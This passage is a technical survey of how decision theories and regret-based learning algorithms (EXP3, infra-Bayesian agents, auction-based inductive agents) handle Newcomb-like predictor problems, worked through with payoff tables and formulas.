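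The argument also works for a predictor that is right only 75 per cent of the time. Such a predictor might toss a coin, simulate the agent on tails, and fill the box at random on heads. The agent could be in any of three situations: real after heads, real after tails, or simulated after tails. One-boxing gains 10 in one of these and loses 1 in each of the other two, so its average advantage is about 2.67 if the agent considers all three equally likely.

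Real predictors may not simulate anyone, so Cooper and colleagues generalise the method. They describe each predictor by a dependence function, which gives its behaviour for every policy the agent might have. The agent then assigns some probability to being the predictor, and this probability is higher if the predictor's behaviour responds more strongly to small changes in the policy. They prove that if the dependence function is differentiable, the ex ante optimal policy is always compatible with causal decision theory under these beliefs.

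More exactly, a policy is compatible if the slope of ex ante expected utility is zero or negative in the direction of every action. If the agent one-boxes with probability $p$ and the predictor fills the box with the same probability, expected utility is $1+9p$. This increases with $p$, so the only compatible policy is to always one-box. EXP3, however, learns to two-box against this predictor.

The condition depends only on the slope, so it can also admit bad policies. In one of their examples, a prisoner has a twin who reasons similarly but less decisively. The best policy is to cooperate with a probability of about 0.88, but the condition also admits never cooperating and cooperating with a probability of about 0.36. It admits the last of these, which gives the lowest expected utility of all, because the slope is zero at a minimum as well as at a maximum. Causal reasoning with these beliefs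 permits the best policy without singling it out. Low policy regret is stricter in this respect, because its benchmark is the best policy in the comparison class.

The results extend to agents with several possible observations, so they also apply to the single mugging. An agent that sees heads might be the real agent after heads or Omega's simulation after tails. Paying gains 10,000 if it is the simulation and loses 100 if it is real, so if the agent gives each a probability of one half, the average gain is 4,950. A causal decision theorist with these beliefs would pay, even without a prior commitment. But Nesov stipulates that Omega always tells the truth. An agent that took this to cover simulations would conclude from Omega's report of heads that it was real, and causal decision theory would again recommend refusing.

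The approach fails for some discontinuous predictors. Cooper and colleagues construct a problem with a discontinuous dependence function in which the best policy is incompatible with causal decision theory under any self-locating beliefs that meet two modest conditions. The first is that the agent gives some probability to being an exact copy of itself that might exist, and recognises that its choice there affects what the copy does. The second is that it gives no probability to situations that cannot occur. The smoothness condition for partially observable Markov games also excludes discontinuous predictors, such as one that fills the box exactly when the probability of one-boxing exceeds one half.

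## How do learning theories made for policy-dependent problems differ?

Policy regret began as a measure for bandit problems, and researchers later extended it to opponents that respond to policies. Vanessa Kosoy and a collaborator who writes as Diffractor developed infra-Bayesianism for agents that cannot hold an exact model of their world, partly because the world may contain predictors that model them. A Bayesian agent assigns a probability to each of a list of complete models, whereas an infra-Bayesian hypothesis can leave some features of the world without probabilities. The agent then judges a policy by its expected loss in the worst case the hypothesis allows.

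### Storing the prediction in a hidden state

*Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* defines a Newcombian problem as a function $\nu$ together with a loss for each possible course of an episode. The function takes the agent's policy and the observations so far, and returns a probability distribution over the next observation. The best policy is the one with the lowest expected loss when the agent has that policy. Cooper and colleagues' ex ante optimal policy meets the same standard.

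In the usual models of reinforcement learning, the environment responds to actions and not to policies, so they have no place for such a function. The infra-Bayesian model gets round this with a hidden state that contains the predicted policy:

1. When an episode starts, the hidden state contains some predicted policy, and the hypothesis leaves open which one.
2. As long as the agent acts as predicted, its observations follow $\nu$ for the predicted policy.
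3. If the agent does anything else, it reaches a logical contradiction, and that branch of events loses all its probability.
4. When the episode ends, the hidden state takes on a new predicted policy, which is again left open.

A branch without probability adds nothing to the expected loss, so a contradiction has the same effect as a loss of 0, the best possible result. An agent that assumes the worst therefore gives little weight to predictions that its own behaviour would contradict. Over one episode, the worst-case loss of a policy $\pi$ is

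$$\max_{\hat\pi}\sum_{h\in C_\pi}\nu^{\hat\pi}(h)\,L(h).$$

Here $\hat\pi$ is the predicted policy, $\nu^{\hat\pi}(h)$ is the probability of the course of events $h$ for an agent with that policy, and $L(h)$ is the loss. The set $C_\pi$ contains every course of events in which all the actions agree with $\pi$.

In Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, the losses are as follows.

| Agent's policy | Predicted to one-box | Predicted to two-box | Worst case |
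|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxing | 1/11 | 0 (contradiction) | 1/11 |
| Two-boxing | 0 (contradiction) | 10/11 | 10/11 |

One-boxing has the lower worst-case loss, so the agent one-boxes. This result depends on the contradictions. Without them, a one-boxer might find the box empty and lose 1, while a two-boxer would lose at most 10/11, so an agent that assumed the worst would two-box. The calculation is the same for any number of episodes. A learning agent that includes this model among its hypotheses must therefore learn to one-box to have low regret whenever the model is true.

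One might object that the model produces one-boxing only because it rules out wrong predictions from the start. In Newcomb's problem, an evidential decision theorist who was certain of the predictor would reach the same answer by the same calculation. The model and evidential decision theory disagree about XOR blackmail, in which a house has a 1 per cent chance of a termite infestation that would do $1,000,000 of damage. A blackmailer who knows whether there are termites and can predict whether the owner will pay may send a letter asking for $1,000. The letter says that either there are no termites and the owner will pay, or there are termites and the owner will not pay. The blackmailer sends it only if this statement is true.

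Evidential decision theory recommends paying, because payment is evidence that there are no termites. But an owner whose policy is to pay receives the letter whenever the house is sound, and loses $10,990 on average, compared with $10,000 for an owner whose policy is to refuse. These are also the worst-case losses in the infra-Bayesian model, so the infra-Bayesian agent refuses. It does pay in counterfactual mugging.

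### Pseudocausality

The model can give the wrong answer when a prediction concerns an observation that the agent may never make. Suppose both boxes are transparent, and a perfect predictor fills the larger one only if it predicts that the agent would one-box on seeing it full. A policy must now specify what the agent does if that box is full and what it does if that box is empty.

| If the box is full | If the box is empty | Actual loss | Worst-case loss in the model |
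|---|---|---|---|
| One-box | One-box | 1/11 | 1 |
| One-box | Two-box | 1/11 | 10/11 |
| Two-box | One-box | 1 | 1 |
| Two-box | Two-box | 10/11 | 10/11 |

The best policies one-box when the box is full. In the model, however, an agent with such a policy has to consider that the predictor might expect it to two-box in that case. The box would then be empty, so the agent would never face a full one and nothing it did would contradict the prediction. Whatever its policy, the agent expects an empty box. It therefore prefers to two-box when the box is empty and is indifferent about what to do when the box is full.

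Pseudocausality is the condition that excludes such cases. A problem satisfies it if there is an optimal policy $\pi^*$ such that, for every policy $\pi$,

$$\text{if every possible outcome under } \pi \text{ lies in } C_{\pi^*}, \text{ then } \pi \text{ is also optimal.}$$

In other words, an agent that follows $\pi^*$ must have some chance of contradicting any prediction that it will follow a worse policy. The original Newcomb problem meets this condition, because a one-boxer always contradicts a prediction of two-boxing. The transparent problem doesn't. Changing only the action at a full box turns either optimal policy into a worse one. A prediction of the worse policy always leads to an empty box, where the two policies act the same, so an agent that follows the optimal policy never contradicts that prediction.

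If a problem satisfies pseudocausality, a theorem guarantees that the model gives the right answer in the long run. Let $L^\gamma$ be the average loss over endless episodes when each episode counts $\gamma$ times as much as the one before. Then

$$\lim_{\gamma\to1}\left|\,\min_\pi \mathbb{E}_{\text{model}}\big[L^\gamma\big]-\min_\pi \mathbb{E}_{\nu}\big[L^\gamma\big]\right|=0,$$

where the expectation in the model is the worst-case one. Policies that become optimal in the model as $\gamma$ approaches 1 also become optimal in the original problem.

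The proof has two parts. First, the worst-case loss is at least the actual loss, because the predicted policy may be the agent's real one. Second, suppose the agent repeats $\pi^*$. Pseudocausality implies that any prediction that raises its loss above the optimum in an episode also has some minimum risk of being contradicted. If that risk is 1 per cent, a history with 1,000 such episodes keeps at most $0.99^{1000}$, or about 0.00004, of its probability, so it adds almost nothing to the expected loss. A history with few such episodes also adds little, because a few episodes hardly affect the average when $\gamma$ is close to 1.

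A little noise makes the transparent problem pseudocausal. Suppose the predictor also fills the box with probability $\varepsilon$ when it expects the agent to two-box at a full box. An agent that would one-box at a full box then has a chance in every episode to prove that prediction wrong. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, always two-boxing has a worst-case average loss of 0.90 over any number of episodes. One-boxing at a full box and two-boxing at an empty one has the same worst-case average loss over a single episode, but this falls to 0.82 over ten episodes and 0.33 over a hundred, and from about 900 episodes on it equals the actual loss of 1/11. The best policy in the model therefore depends on how often the agent expects to face the problem.

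In the model without noise, the agent must plan for an observation that is impossible if the prediction of two-boxing is correct. A learning agent that made this observation would normally abandon the hypothesis that ruled it out, which is a reason not to expect success in such problems.

### What repetition does in each theory

Policy regret in its original form needs repetition because the adversary reacts to the learner's past actions. In the infra-Bayesian model, the predictor may instead read the agent's policy before every episode and ignore everything the agent has done. The agent treats the predictor's dependence on its policy as a hypothesis about the world, and needs repetition to get evidence for or against it. An agent that has accepted this hypothesis one-boxes even in the last round, because the last prediction also depends on its policy. The same framework can represent the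 copying predictor by using a state that records the agent's previous choice.

Policy regret has an advantage in the transparent problem. If a learner treats the four policies as four actions, and the predictor sees which policy the learner has drawn for the episode, the predictor counts as an oblivious adversary. EXP3 then learns to one-box when it sees a full box, without any noise. Its usual bound implies that, on average, it picks a policy that two-boxes at a full box in at most about 4,100 of a million episodes. Pseudocausality doesn't affect EXP3, because the algorithm compares the losses that followed each policy without having to explain them.

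But trial and error becomes impractical as problems grow. With two actions and 20 possible observations, there are over a million policies to try. Infra-Bayesian agents are meant to learn faster by using hypotheses about how the world works. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, whose first author is Diffractor, gives regret bounds for two such settings, linear bandits and reinforcement learning with a finite table of states. These bounds improve on earlier ones but don't account for how much computation the learner needs. The paper's algorithm forms its beliefs in much the same way as the logical inductors that Demski uses for policy selection.

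### Experiments with infra-Bayesian agents

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* presents a first implementation for simple problems without changing states. Its version of Newcomb's problem has the payoffs used here. The agent chooses a probability $p$ of one-boxing. A predictor with accuracy $\alpha$ reads this policy and predicts one-boxing with probability

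$$p(2\alpha-1)+(1-\alpha).$$

A perfect predictor therefore predicts one-boxing with probability $p$, and a predictor with accuracy 0.5 guesses at random. The agent's expected payoff is then $11-10\alpha+(20\alpha-11)p$, which rises with $p$ if the accuracy $\alpha$ is above 0.55 and falls if $\alpha$ is below 0.55. At $\alpha=0.55$, every policy earns 5.5.

In simulations averaged over 1,000 episodes, the agent consistently chose the best policy on either side of this threshold and earned the corresponding payoff. The paper also reports optimal behaviour in other games with predictors, including some where the best policy is to choose at random.

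These results show less about learning than the paper's title might suggest, because the agent receives the payoff table and the predictor's accuracy in advance and has nothing to learn. With no uncertainty left, the worst case is also the expected case, and any agent that maximised the formula above would do equally well. The paper argues that a causal decision theorist would two-box but does not test one, and it accepts that an evidential decision theorist would also one-box. The experiment does confirm that evaluating policies instead of actions is enough to make an agent one-box against a predictor that leads EXP3 to two-box.

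A bandit experiment in the same paper shows how the infra-Bayesian standard differs from policy regret. One arm gives a reward of 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the other with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. The probabilities may change every round, by a mechanism the agent knows nothing about. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls the second arm, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4, even if the first arm repeatedly gives more. If the probabilities were always 0.7 and 0.4, the agent's policy regret would be 0.3 per round, although it had done as well as it could guarantee under its hypothesis. EXP3 would find the better arm there. It would also average at least about 0.4 in the long run under any mechanism, because its external regret is low and the second arm's expected reward is always at least 0.4.

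Assuming the worst is more useful when exploration is dangerous. In a further experiment, two arms pay 1 with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7, and the agent must learn which is better. In risky worlds, the better arm also has some chance of a loss of 1,000. When 99 per cent of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent and a Bayesian agent with the correct prior both had a median regret of 9.6, compared with about 610 for a Bayesian agent that had put the risk at 1 per cent. When only 1 per cent were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution led to a regret of 39.6, compared with 0.4 for a Bayesian agent with the correct prior. The paper states that its regret bounds are still linear.

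### When low regret means low reward

Infra-Bayesian agents minimise their worst-case loss rather than their worst-case regret. A comment on *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* explains why. Kosoy probably wrote it, since it answers a question addressed to Kosoy and Diffractor and refers to "our decision rule". The comment's main point is that minimising worst-case regret doesn't combine well with learning. The nearest equivalent is the theory of adversarial bandits, but its guarantees contain "a hidden obliviousness assumption" when interpreted as a decision principle.

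The assumption comes in when someone infers from low external regret that no repeated action would have done much better, which only low policy regret can show. The proofs don't need the assumption, since they also cover adaptive adversaries. The comment adds that minimising adversarial regret in Markov decision processes takes too much data. Nguyen-Tang and Arora's lower bound for opponents that switch policies unpredictably is consistent with this.

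An appendix to *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, by Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, contains a stronger objection. In its version of Newcomb's problem, the payoffs depend on the agent's probability $p$ of one-boxing. One-boxing pays $\tfrac14+\tfrac p2$, and two-boxing pays $\tfrac p4$ more. The agent's expected payoff is

$$\frac14+\frac p2+\frac{(1-p)p}{4},$$

which rises from 1/4 for a two-boxer to 3/4 for a one-boxer. External regret compares this with the payoff of two-boxing at the same $p$, and the difference is $p^2/4$. An agent that minimises external regret must therefore always two-box, which gives it the lowest payoff available.

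The objection does not apply to policy regret if the comparator is a policy and the predictor responds to it. The best comparator then always one-boxes and earns 3/4, so the policy regret per round is $(1-p)(2-p)/4$.

| Probability of one-boxing | Expected payoff | External regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5625 | 0.0625 | 0.1875 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 |

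The original definition of policy regret is still vulnerable because the predictor still reads the learner's algorithm when a comparator replaces the learner's actions. If a learner one-boxes with probability $p$ regardless of history, its policy regret is again $p^2/4$ per round.

In another variant in the appendix, both choices pay $\tfrac14+\tfrac p2$. Every learner then has zero external regret, although a one-boxer earns three times as much as a two-boxer. Policy regret with policies as comparators is $(1-p)/2$ per round, so it distinguishes the one-boxer from the two-boxer.

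Oesterheld and colleagues also object that low external regret may require an agent to randomise. Suppose one option pays 1/2 for certain, and the other pays 1 if the agent's program picks the safe option and 0 if it doesn't. A deterministic agent has an external regret of 1/2 whichever option it takes, because the other would have paid 1/2 more given the same prediction. Suppose instead that the agent can randomise, and the prediction comes from a separate run of its program with separate random draws. Picking the safe option half the time reduces external regret to 0 and earns 0.5 on average. Picking it three-quarters of the time earns 0.5625, the highest possible average, but has an external regret of about 0.19. Policy regret favours the higher payoff here too, provided the comparators include randomised policies.

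### Learning from promises

Oesterheld and colleagues propose a criterion of rationality that uses only the rewards an agent actually receives, so it never has to settle what another action would have paid. In each round, the agent chooses an option and estimates its reward. It also considers a list of hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a reward. The criterion has two requirements:

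- The agent's estimates must not exceed its rewards on average in the long run.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must keep testing it by following its recommendations. The agent may go on rejecting the hypothesis only if its rewards in those tests fall short of its promises by a total that grows without limit.

They build such an agent by holding an auction in every round. Each hypothesis bids the reward it predicts, up to the limit of its wealth, and the agent follows the highest bidder's recommendation. The winner pays its bid and receives the actual reward, so a hypothesis that predicts too much loses wealth and influence. Small allowances let even a poor hypothesis eventually bid enough to be tested again.

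If some option always pays at least a certain amount when the agent takes it, the agent learns to average at least that amount. With a perfect predictor, one-boxing pays 10 whenever the agent does it, so the agent learns to one-box. This holds even if the predictor's memory is unlimited.

However, the criterion deliberately considers only the reward in the current round and ignores any effect on later ones. If the agent faces the copying predictor and its hypotheses can take its previous choice into account, the same guarantee requires its average reward to be at least the average of what two-boxing would earn in each round, given the choice it actually made in the round before. One-boxing earns 1 less than this each time, so the agent must two-box in almost every round and, like plain EXP3, has linear policy regret.
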